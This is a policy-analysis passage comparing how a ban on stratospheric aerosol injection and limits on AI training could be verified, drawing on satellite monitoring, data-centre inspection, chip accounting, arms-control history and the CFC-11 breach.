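### Losing the instruments

The stratosphere will soon be harder to observe. Reflective's *Securing continuity in climate monitoring* warns that several important monitoring systems will stop operating before their replacements are working, a problem it calls "particularly stark in the stratosphere", citing a 2025 article by Salawitch and colleagues. SAGE III, for example, can't outlast the International Space Station, which will probably come down in the early 2030s, years before the planned lidar satellite LUCE could launch.

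Reflective is mainly concerned that scientists would lose the records they need to judge the effects of SAI. A gap of even a few months makes it harder to separate an artificial change from a natural one. A verifier would have the same problem, because the test that Lange and colleagues used relies on measurements from earlier years. If an eruption or a large wildfire happened during the gap, the verifier wouldn't know how much of the haze it measured afterward came from that event. A government accused of spraying could blame the eruption or fire, and the verifier would have less evidence to contradict it.

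The loss would have less effect on the search for fresh plumes of gas. Satellites that measure SO2 have other users, such as air-quality agencies and airlines, and Europe launched two new SO2 instruments in 2025. Outsiders could therefore probably still detect a programme large enough to change the climate, but they would find it harder to estimate its size, follow the droplets or notice solid particles. Satellite launch and retirement dates are also public, so a government planning to cheat could wait until monitoring was weaker.

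Reflective proposes checking every few years for upcoming gaps and filling them with aircraft campaigns and extra balloon launches. Balloons are cheap enough for this to be realistic, but they would have to fly throughout the gap, and seven sites are few for representing the whole stratosphere.

### Checking an SAI ban from public data

A country without satellites could still do much of the checking itself. Sentinel-5P data is free, and NOAA shares its balloon data publicly. A small team with the right training could look for unexplained SO2 every day. Reflective plans to model in advance what injections at different places, heights and rates would look like. If it publishes the results, the team could compare the data with them.

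A country could also fly its own balloons. NOAA's instruments cost about $15,000 each, so weekly launches would cost about $780,000 a year if the country recovered none of them. NOAA recovers most of its instruments. Several countries in a region could share the cost if they agreed beforehand on who would launch and when.

Relying on another state's satellite is riskier if that state is the suspect, since it could withhold data, publish it late or alter it. Hiding a plume this way would be hard, because Europe, the United States, China and South Korea all operate instruments that measure SO2. If China changed only its own data, for example, the plume would still show up in data from the European satellite, which passes over the same places. Other governments can also check an accusation based on public data more easily than one based on secret intelligence, because they can repeat the analysis.

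A country that relies on free satellite data could lose it. The satellites' owners are not obliged to replace one that fails, and the country has little influence over their budgets.

### Watching computing sites from outside

Public researchers have also learned a lot about AI data centres, though mostly about sites whose owners had already announced them. In November 2025, Epoch AI launched a public directory of more than a dozen large sites. The Federation of American Scientists has published two case studies of how much satellite images add to what companies say.

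The first is a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, which is building it, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structure was complete. An image from 3 April showed parts of the foundations still missing, and in August the steel was only nearing completion. Khazna had also promised to open the data centre by September 2025, but later postponed the first phase to December 2026.

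The other case is Colossus, which xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. With 200,000 chips and a planned supply of 300 megawatts, it was one of the largest AI sites in operation when the Federation studied it in late 2025. Larger sites were on the way, including Meta's Hyperion, which is meant to reach a gigawatt and cover almost as much land as Manhattan. Epoch AI's method of counting cooling equipment gave an estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, which is correct but imprecise.

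Outsiders also caught a breach at Colossus. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aircraft showed 35 on the site by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Outsiders could detect the breach because the turbines stood outdoors, the permits were public and nobody stopped the aircraft from flying past. A government hiding a computing site could conceal the turbines, keep the permits secret and keep aircraft away.

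The Federation considers satellite images much better for following construction than for finding a site or monitoring it once it is running. Searching a whole country with commercial images would also be expensive. They cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so a single pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost at least $144 million at list prices. Governments with their own satellites avoid this cost but still need analysts to study the images.

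Thermal images might also show whether a data centre is running at all, which would be useful if a government claimed to have switched it off. The company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can distinguish heat sources 3.5 metres apart, and the Federation suggests testing such images on working data centres.

Electricity data is harder to get. The Memphis utility published the capacity of the substations that supply Colossus, but few governments would let a foreign rival see such records, especially for a secret site. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to generate at least tens of megawatts. A military with reactors like these could power a hidden site without the public grid, which would leave no utility records.

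Trade records are more promising, but only for some states. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, that three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. These companies' home governments can find out who buys new equipment, while most other governments must rely on company reports and leaks. Baker and colleagues add that data centres need many other specialised components, whose suppliers might reveal an undeclared site.

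People who work at a site are probably the best source, because they can say what it is for. But the number who know might be small. Scher and colleagues quote the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute. A government could keep such a small group loyal, isolated and well paid.

### What only a few states can learn

Anyone can buy satellite images of data centres. Recruiting informants, intercepting communications and breaking into computer networks might reveal undeclared use of a site, but these methods are not commercially available. A few large intelligence services use all three on a large scale, and outsiders cannot reliably judge how well they would work against a secret training run.

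In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways an operator might disguise the rhythm of a training run in power data, and only one worked. Varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree hid the run in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of such runs. An intelligence service that secretly gained access to the right meter could therefore learn a lot, but a country without such a service has no comparable option.

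MIRI's draft treaty would build this inequality into the system. The United States and China would each verify compliance independently, using their own intelligence services, and the treaty's technical body would have to give both everything it collected. Other members would be encouraged to contribute intelligence, but the draft doesn't promise them the same access. Scher and colleagues think it would be unprecedented to give the technical body an adequate intelligence service of its own.

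The IAEA has used satellite images and documents from member states to investigate Iran's undeclared enrichment of uranium, and intelligence led it to ask for a special inspection in North Korea. An AI agency could use its members' intelligence in the same way. However, governments often refuse to reveal how they know something, so smaller members might have to take an accusation on trust, whereas with SAI they could check the satellite data themselves.

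### What a promise not to interfere would cover

An SAI treaty could reuse most of the 1972 wording. The parties would promise not to jam, blind or hack each other's satellites or tamper with their data. They would also have to protect research balloons and aircraft. Balloons drift, and in 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese one that had crossed the country, so the parties might need to agree on markings and advance notice.

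The promise about concealment would need to cover different practices than it did in 1972. An operator could hide an injection by spreading the gas very thinly, spraying just after a volcanic eruption, or switching off the signals that aircraft broadcast to show their position. The treaty could name these practices. It should also commit the states that own the satellites to keep publishing their data. The 1972 treaties did not need this commitment because both parties had their own satellites.

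Scher and colleagues copied both promises into their draft AI treaty but left out the exemption for existing construction practices. That exemption would have mattered much more for data centres than it did for missiles, because AI chips always run indoors. The Federation notes that some of Amazon's data centres show no clear signs of their cooling equipment from above, for ordinary design reasons. Under the exemption, a government could hide a site by building it the same way. Without it, governments will argue about which roofs count as deliberate concealment, so a workable rule would probably have to list forbidden practices, such as putting AI chips underground or inside military bases.

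Even a strict rule against interfering with verification would protect only methods that reveal buildings. The 1972 promise covers verification that is consistent with international law, which includes satellites but not spies or hackers. No government would agree to leave foreign hackers alone inside its data centres, since anyone who can see what the chips are doing may also be able to steal the model.

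Scher and colleagues therefore concede that national technical means would not be enough, and try to protect informants. Their draft forbids retaliation against people who report violations, cancels any secrecy agreement that would stop them, and offers asylum to them and their families. Asylum might work for an engineer who can leave the country, but the ban on retaliation would depend on the engineer's own government, which might be running the secret project.

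## What would each regime need from the party being watched?

Outsiders can find a large data centre, but they can't tell whether somebody is training a forbidden model inside it unless the owner shows them. A limit on AI training therefore depends on cooperative measures such as declarations and inspections. A ban on SAI might not need them, at least if its purpose is to protect the climate.

### What the owner would declare

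The most detailed work on verifying limits on AI training is a working paper by Baker and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. They interviewed 18 experts and released the paper before formal peer review. Their verification methods are meant for large operations and might miss smaller ones.

Under their scheme, every organisation with a large stock of AI chips would declare which chips it owns and what it uses them for. The verifier, either another government or an international body, would then have to establish four things:

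1. The declared work really happened as described.
2. The declared work follows the rules.
3. The known sites did no undeclared work.
4. There are no undeclared sites.

A party that wants to cheat has to defeat only one of these checks. Even perfect records from every known data centre would not reveal a forbidden run in an unknown one.

Declaring how chips are used would reveal more than declaring where they are. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so governments might also agree to say where their chips are. But a declaration of use would include the model's weights, training data and code, which are the most valuable things an AI company has. Baker and colleagues want owners to submit these through technology that lets a verifier test them without being able to read or copy them.

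### Counting the chips

Counting chips needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Baker and colleagues would also follow a random sample of chips from the factory until they are destroyed.

Sampling makes this cheaper than it sounds. If a state has secretly moved a fraction $f$ of its registered chips, and inspectors ask to see $n$ chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one turns out to be missing is

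$$1-(1-f)^n$$

Suppose a state has registered a million chips and diverted 10,000, enough for a hidden site that satellites might miss. The diverted fraction $f$ is then 1%, and 300 checks would have a 95% chance of exposing the diversion. The inspectors must choose the chips themselves, and each chip needs an identity that is hard to copy so that the state can't show them the same chip twice.

The method can't find unregistered chips, and a register started today might lack many of the 4.5 million chips whose owners Epoch AI could not name.

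Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer messages from servers in known places, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer that arrives within a thousandth of a second of the server's message must come from less than 150 kilometres away. This discloses only a rough location and requires no site visits, but the chip has to sign its answers with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could use another device to answer in the chip's place.

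### Checking what the chips did

If inspectors have confirmed that a site holds 100,000 H100s, it can do 9 million chip-days of work in a 90-day quarter. The owner declares work that adds up to this total, and the verifier has to judge whether that work would really have kept the chips busy. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. Declared work that runs unusually slowly, or chips that draw more power than the work requires, would suggest that the owner is hiding something.

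The more precisely the verifier can account for chip use, the less a cheat can hide. If the verifier can account for only 95% of the chip-days, 450,000 remain unexplained. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days at 40% of full speed, so fifteen such runs would fit into the gap. A run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP could not be hidden there, because it takes 14.5 million chip-days, more than the whole site can supply in the quarter. But at a site with a million chips, the same 5% gap would be large enough to hide that run within a year.

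The 5% is an assumption. Baker and colleagues give no figure, but they expect accounting with external sensors to be imprecise and think it suits rules under which a small undeclared share doesn't matter. Such accounting could support a cap near the size of today's largest training runs, but not the cap in MIRI's draft.

The verifier also has to check that the owner hasn't invented some of the declared work. Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. A verifier could pick a random segment between two saved copies, repeat the training from the earlier copy with the declared data and code, and compare the result with the later copy. By the same formula as before, if 5% of the declared work is invented, repeating 60 random segments would give a 95% chance of exposing the fraud. This assumes that repeating an invented segment always reveals it, but researchers have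 found ways to fake such records, and no test yet catches every fake.

Repeating the work requires a computer that both sides trust. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies and runs the machines, while the model's owner controls the room around them and checks everything that leaves it. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order".

They consider limits on the cables between chips more promising. Inspectors would allow groups of, say, 128 chips to exchange data quickly among themselves but give each group only a slow connection to the rest of the site. The connection would be fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for the volume of data that thousands of chips exchange when training one model. Inspectors would have to check the cabling but wouldn't need to see any code. A group of 128 H100s could still complete $10^{24}$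 FLOP in about seven and a half months, so this method too works better for a high cap than for a low one.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the methods into six layers. Each layer, if fully developed, could cover all four checks on its own, so a party that cheated would have to evade every layer in use.

| Layer | What the owner has to accept | What it could show | State of development |
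|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips that run only approved system software and sign records of their work | Which code and data produced a model | Some chips have early versions, which experts expect to be breakable |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables between servers or chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
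| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors near the chips and a trusted computer for analysis | Whether the declared work explains all the computing | Sensors are simple, but the analysis is unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | Private contact between staff and verifiers | Whatever an employee knows and will disclose | Usable now, reliability unclear |
| Interviews | Questions to staff within an agreed scope | Contradictions and slips | Usable now, reliability unclear |
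| National intelligence | Nothing | Whatever agencies can find out | Already in use, reliability unclear |

Records made by the chip itself would be the most informative. Secure boot makes a chip start only with approved system software, and the chip holds a secret key that its owner can't read. The software could use this key to sign a certificate for every piece of work, stating for example that a certain model came from certain data and code. The set of certificates would also have to be complete, so that an owner couldn't throw away the one for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues outline a way to guarantee this, but nobody has built it.

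The weakness of this approach is that the chip reports on its own work. Chip companies put speed before security, and researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the chips' protections. In 2024 alone, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. A flaw in the hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion, and replacing all 20.2 million of the world's frontier AI chips at the same price per chip would cost about $600 billion.

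Network taps and sensors avoid this problem because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. The watched government would fear that the devices were spying on it, so both sides would have to agree on the design, oversee the manufacture and take random samples apart. A precise system might need one device per chip, which would mean millions in total. Scher and Thiergart think that one type, a secure processor attached to each chip, could be ready in less than two years. In 2024, funders granted $4.1 million, roughly the price of 140 H100s, for research on this idea.

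The layers that depend on people need no new hardware, and they can catch tampering with the other layers. OpenAI credited 287 people on GPT-4 and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 on Gemini, and anyone on a team that size might report a violation. To make reporting easier, Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between employees and verifiers. If every employee attends, an employer can't tell who reported something. But AI systems that write code may shrink the already small team that a secret project would need.

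A ban on algorithm research would reach still further into laboratories. The methods Scher lists for checking such a ban include search warrants and reviews of training code. He warns that some of his 28 methods may prove undesirable on closer inspection.

### What AI companies allow already

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could test whether a model has dangerous abilities, and they might notice if staff ignored a safety rule. They could not show that a company, or a government using the company's staff, had no other models elsewhere. The pledges are also voluntary, and a company may be much more willing to admit evaluators it has chosen than inspectors sent by a rival state.

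The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on a pilot that is closer to what a treaty would need. It used a chip feature called Confidential Computing. Each party supplies encrypted data that can be read only by a program both have examined. The tester doesn't see the model, the developer doesn't see the test questions, and both receive a signed result. Because the parties were cooperating, the pilot shows that the procedure works but not that it would withstand a government trying to defeat it.

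### What a ban on SAI might ask for

An SAI treaty could borrow cooperative measures from older agreements about missiles and aircraft. Under a 2002 code of conduct agreed in The Hague, for example, more than a hundred governments promise to announce ballistic missile and space launches in advance. Parties to an SAI ban could likewise announce flights above about 18 kilometres, where few aircraft go.

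Air forces would object, because some of those few aircraft are on reconnaissance missions. A ban meant only to protect the climate could exempt these flights. The American U-2 spy plane carries a little over 2 tonnes, so thirty of them flying every day carrying only SO2 would release about 25,000 tonnes a year, or 2.5% of a significant violation.

Announcements would do little against injection near the poles, because ordinary cargo aircraft could do it. Evidence would be easier to find on the ground, since a day's supply of SO2 for a tenth of a degree of cooling would fill about sixty railway tank wagons. Inspectors with access to the airfield could look for the storage tanks and check the aircraft's cargo.

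Inspecting a civilian cargo airport would reveal few secrets. But governments would also have reason to suspect military bases, since air forces own refuelling aircraft that already carry up to about 90 tonnes of liquid. Inspectors looking for sulphur there would also see how many of these aircraft were ready for war. A treaty could avoid this by letting the accused state fly a suspect aircraft to another airport, where inspectors would sample its tanks.

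The nearest model for shared instruments is the 1992 Open Skies Treaty. Its members flew over each other's territory with cameras that all of them had approved, and any member could obtain the pictures. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Sharing instruments that measure the air would require less of each country, because none would have to admit foreign aircraft. Each country could launch the same type of balloon from its own territory and publish the readings. A country might falsify its readings, but the air would soon reach other countries, whose balloons would measure it too.

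If the ban only has to stop programmes that could change the climate, detecting them probably requires no cooperation from the government being watched, because satellites should reveal them. Cooperation would still help with doubtful cases. A government accused after a volcanic eruption could clear itself by opening an airfield to inspectors, and one that ran a declared experiment could add an identifying tracer to the gas it releases.

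A ban on all tests and development would need much more, because satellites cannot detect a balloon test or an aircraft design. Verifiers would have to inspect aerospace companies and research laboratories, where they could also learn about military aircraft and commercial products. This ban would face many of the same objections as a limit on AI training.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state could use it to gain a military advantage, and that these requirements often conflict.

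Their model has one state that might arm and another that might watch it. An agreement without inspections is possible if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda G$$

The left side is what a cheating state risks losing. $S$ is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the watching state can use it to reward compliance. $\lambda$ is the chance that one attempt to arm succeeds, and $\tau$ is the chance that the watching state notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The right side is the temptation to cheat. $G$ is the gain from success compared with being punished, and $k$ is the cost of trying. $\delta$ is slightly below 1, so future gains count a little less than present ones.

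To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose that $\delta$ is almost 1, an attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success and costs 1 unit, and the agreement saves 10 units. If success is worth 40 units, the agreement holds as long as the watching state would notice at least 22% of attempts. If success is worth 100 units, the state has to notice at least 89%. If it is worth 200, even perfect monitoring can't deter cheating.

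Coe and Vaynman did not have cases quite like SAI or AI training in mind, but their condition helps explain the difference between the two. A party cheating on an SAI ban has to fly for years to get the benefit, so its chance of success in any one month is close to zero, and moderate monitoring from outside is enough. A party cheating on AI training limits might finish in a few weeks, at a known site where outsiders would notice almost nothing. The model's value is uncertain, and a government that expected it to bring lasting dominance would be very hard to deter.

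Inspections would raise $\tau$, but they could also make the watched state easier to attack. In the model, the watching state may then do better by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it has learned. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the watched state can safely allow more monitoring than the minimum needed to deter cheating.

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 avoided the problem because they limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards. Spies and newspapers could count them, so the treaties contained no inspections. Limits on land and air forces would have needed inspectors, whom Britain refused partly because its ministers feared they would discover how few weapons the country had in stock. A government that is behind in AI may have the same reason for keeping inspectors out.

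Iraq's refusal had worse consequences. In the years before the 2003 war, it obstructed weapons inspectors, mainly at presidential palaces and the offices of the service that protected Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had no weapons programme to hide but feared, with some reason, that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had one.

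Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain which technologies cause the most trouble. They examined how easily outsiders can tell the military use of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves from their civilian use, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each one.

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But the technology has few uses, and inspectors who visit a reactor learn little about a country's tanks or ships. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why so many states accepted IAEA inspectors. Long-range missiles in the 1970s were even easier to verify, because by then they looked different from space rockets and sat in silos that satellites could see.

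Verification is hardest when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Verifiers then need close access, which exposes many unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" and place cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology (since 1970) in it. They found only one arms control agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

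Neither SAI nor AI training is a weapon, so placing them in this scheme takes some judgement. SAI seems to belong with the missiles. Hardly anyone has an ordinary reason to put thousands of tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere, and monitors can find it without entering a factory or a barracks. An air sample shows how much sulphur passed by and roughly when. It reveals almost nothing about the military or industry of the country that released the sulphur, and little about the country that collected the sample beyond where its aircraft or balloon was.

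AI training looks much more like the dead zone. The same chips can be used to train a forbidden model, answer customers' questions and analyse intelligence, often in the same building. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, disclosing even basic facts such as the location and capacity of the chips could reveal strategic information.

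Governments could make AI sites less sensitive by keeping military computing in separate buildings, so that inspecting a civilian site revealed less. But they would then want to exempt the military buildings, where a forbidden run could take place. According to Coe and Vaynman, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar gap, because it provided for thorough monitoring of civilian nuclear facilities but did not give inspectors easy access to military bases.

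Politics can also matter more than technology. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can lead rivals to take a calculated risk on an agreement, sometimes one with intensive verification.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect some of the sites of ambiguous tremors. It asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. The two countries also disagreed about other things, including how inspections would work, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

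Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from seismology. To see why they couldn't have, suppose fifty tremors a year remained unexplained and one of them was a bomb. Three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. Inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors, but neither government could learn from science how much of the remaining risk to accept.

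Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks a limit on AI could fail in a similar way and that better monitoring might make this more likely. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare large training runs in advance. Even limited data about chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could gather its computing power for military use. As a rival's AI gets better at analysing such data, the rival can infer more from it, including from records stored years earlier.

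The watched government therefore hands over less. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, which opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital can use to demand more access. More access increases the fear of spying, and the cycle repeats. Some of these opponents will have found real weaknesses, while others will want to stop the agreement and will present every imaginable way to cheat as proof that it can't work.

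The essay is an argument from history and offers no data on how governments would react. Better monitoring also seems to have helped in one Cold War case. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the growing difference between missiles and space rockets. On either account, the United States could learn more without asking for more access. Daley's warning applies much better to devices inside a data centre than to satellites.

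Spying is therefore a weak objection to monitoring for SAI. A more sensitive balloon instrument would find smaller plumes without revealing much else, so the watched government would have no new reason to resist it. Spying would become a concern only if the ban covered development and inspectors had to enter laboratories.

Daley doesn't consider a limit on AI hopeless. He notes that a large training cluster is easier to observe than biotechnology, because it needs chips from a few suppliers and a lot of power. He recommends that the two sides test monitoring methods together before they negotiate, as an international group of seismologists and other scientists did for about two decades before the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. He accepts that AI moves too fast for the testing to take that long.

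### Records that disclose only compliance

The obvious reply to Daley is to design monitoring that discloses only whether a party is complying. This has worked at least once. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles had to prevent new ones from leaving a factory that also made permitted missiles. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. The two sides settled for more limited access, and the Americans devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving the factory was banned, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

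The AI equivalent would be a trusted computer that examines everything and reports only "pass" or "fail". This would protect the model itself very well. The weights of a large open model take up 1,000 gigabytes, or 8 trillion bits. Each answer gives away at most one bit, so at one answer a day, stealing the weights would take about 22 billion years.

The answers could still reveal smaller secrets. A long series of them, combined with satellite images and electricity data, might show when a laboratory starts its big projects. Daley wants designers to measure this leakage and let the watched party check what the monitors collected and kept. He calls the property "filterability" and admits that no one knows whether monitoring of frontier computing can achieve it against a hostile government.

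The tests so far give limited support. Daley cites a study that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but it did not involve a whole monitoring system or a state adversary. The British pilot with Anthropic involved willing partners. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects Confidential Computing in current chips to fail against some methods available to states. It suggests that the parties build and guard data centres jointly. For hardware-based monitoring in general, it reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

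Governments could also ask a neutral organisation to look at everything and report only violations. That works only if the organisation can keep what it sees secret. The CIA reportedly infiltrated the UN inspections in Iraq, and the weights of a leading AI model would be at least as tempting a target.

Most of the technical methods need years of development, but Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace them in the meantime. A government that wanted a limit on AI training soon would therefore have to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres, and they would learn far more than whether the data centres complied.

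## Would a breach be found in time, and traced to the right party?

Inspectors inside a data centre might establish that a forbidden training run had taken place there. By then the run could have been over for weeks, with copies of the model in several other places. Other governments also need time to make a cheat stop, so the warning they get is

$$W = T_{\text{harm}} - T_{\text{detect}} - T_{\text{respond}}$$

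where $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the start of the breach until the harm is done, and the other two terms are the times it takes to notice and to act. The IAEA reasons in a similar way when it sets detection deadlines by how fast a state could make bomb parts. If $W$ is negative, the others learn of the breach too late to prevent it.

### The time left to act

With SAI, the harm builds up slowly. Suppose an operator starts at 1 Tg S a year, which would eventually cool the Earth by about 0.2°C, and outsiders take six months to notice and another year to stop the flights. If the surface temperature lags behind the aerosol layer by about four years, a common rough figure for the upper ocean, the Earth will have cooled by only 0.03°C when the flights stop. The cooling would peak about a year later at around 0.05°C, which is less than the Earth's average temperature naturally varies from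 year to year, and fade over the following decade. The operator would have to keep flying for about four years to cool the Earth by 0.1°C.

Stopping the flights would not restore any harvests that farmers had lost to a weak monsoon in those eighteen months, whether or not the flights had weakened the monsoon.

A programme that has run for decades is different, because stopping it suddenly would itself cause harm. Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Policy*, a paper mostly by staff of the geoengineering company Stardust, say the masking effect would disappear within one to three years. The surface would take somewhat longer to respond. Assuming the same four-year lag, ending a programme that had been hiding 1°C of warming would warm the surface by about 0.6°C in the first five years, roughly five times the recent rate. Governments that discovered such a programme would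 probably want to wind it down gradually, even if they had opposed it from the start. But a programme of 1,100 flights a day would probably be noticed before then, so the more likely case is a well-known programme that nobody has managed to stop.

An AI training run leaves much less time. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP can be over in a month on a thousand H100s, or in seven hours on 100,000. Even if a power meter triggered an alert within a day, the run at the larger site would be over before inspectors could stop it. A run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would take the larger site about five months, which leaves time to respond if the alert comes in the first month or two. Building the site takes even longer, and satellites can observe the construction.

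Stopping a run halfway also achieves less than one might expect. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and someone could carry the latest copy to another site and continue. Even if nobody continues, a developer who gets half the planned compute ends up only about eight months behind where the full run would have put them, because better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed. The gap is less than five months if algorithms improve as fast as Ho and colleagues estimate. Both figures slightly understate the setback, because developers usually make the smallest and most careful adjustments at the end of a run.

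A trained model is easy to copy. One with 1,000 gigabytes of weights fits on a portable drive and takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. Daley writes that a regime "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a run only after somebody has trained and copied the model.

Discovering a breach would still have some value. Other governments could repair software that the model might attack and restrict the cheat's supply of chips. They could also punish the cheat, which might deter future breaches. Running thousands of copies of the model would take large sites that satellites might find. The value of discovery depends on how long the cheat's advantage lasts. Daley thinks governments could want mutual warning if neither expected a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. A government that did expect a lasting monopoly would accept the punishment and keep the model.

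### A banned gas that came back

Scientists have already caught a breach of one global ban by measuring the air. The gas was CFC-11, which manufacturers once used in insulating foam and large cooling systems. Because it destroys ozone in the stratosphere, the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required all countries to stop producing it by 2010. Governments report their own production, and they had reported almost none since 2006.

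Old foam still leaks CFC-11, and scientists expected the gas's concentration in the air to fall faster as less of it remained in the foam. But the decline held steady from 2002 to 2012 and then slowed by about half. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%.

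Montzka and his team had to rule out innocent explanations. Sunlight destroys CFC-11 in the stratosphere, so a change in the winds that carry it there could slow its decline without any new emissions. The team simulated those winds and found that the changes could account for up to half of the apparent rise, but not all of it. The gap in concentration between the Northern Hemisphere, where most industry is, and the Southern had also grown by 50%, and in the simulations it grew only when emissions did. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall together with other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia, which it had not done before 2013. Faster leaks from old foam seemed improbable, because the leak rate would have had to double in 15 years. The team concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

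*Nature* received the article on the rise in CFC-11 emissions in November 2017 and published it in May 2018. The rise had started in about 2013, so the world learned of the breach four to five years after it began. The delay was partly due to the small size of the signal. The air already held between 5 and 6 million tonnes of CFC-11, so the extra 13,000 tonnes emitted each year added only about 0.2%.

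### Finding the source

The global figures showed that the extra gas came from the Northern Hemisphere, and measurements at Mauna Loa pointed towards eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, then investigated foam makers on the ground and, by its own account (EIA, 2021), exposed massive illegal use of CFC-11 in China's foam industry. Atmospheric scientists used wind data to calculate the origin of polluted air reaching two measuring stations downwind of eastern China, in South Korea and Japan. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019), published a year after the first alarm, attributed 40% to 60% of the global rise to eastern China, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

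NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) gives the later estimates for both areas, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | Whole world | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012, before the breach | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014 to 2017 or 2018, during it | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, found that global emissions had dropped by 18,000 tonnes in a single year and were back at their old level before the pandemic began. China had inspected its factories in late 2018 and 2019 and announced stricter enforcement, but the inspectors found far too little production to explain the emissions. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, say only that "timely reporting" and action by Chinese industry and government were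 perhaps responsible for the decline.

Eastern China accounts for about 7,000 of the 13,000 extra tonnes a year. Nobody located the source of the rest, a failure NOAA blames on gaps in the observing network. Those emissions fell as well, so whoever was responsible seems to have stopped without being named. But the World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) concluded that the data were too uncertain to determine whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped.

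The amount of gas that factories had made was uncertain too, because most of it was probably still inside foam. Montzka and colleagues estimated unreported production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018, several times what had escaped. They calculated that between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of illegal CFC-11 remained in products at the start of 2020. It will leak out for decades, but they expect it to do little damage to the ozone layer as long as production has stopped.

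Later measurements are mixed. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that emissions of CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside CFC-11, have kept falling. But *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* finds that the region still emitted about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Carbon tetrachloride is also used legally to make other chemicals, so these emissions don't prove a breach.

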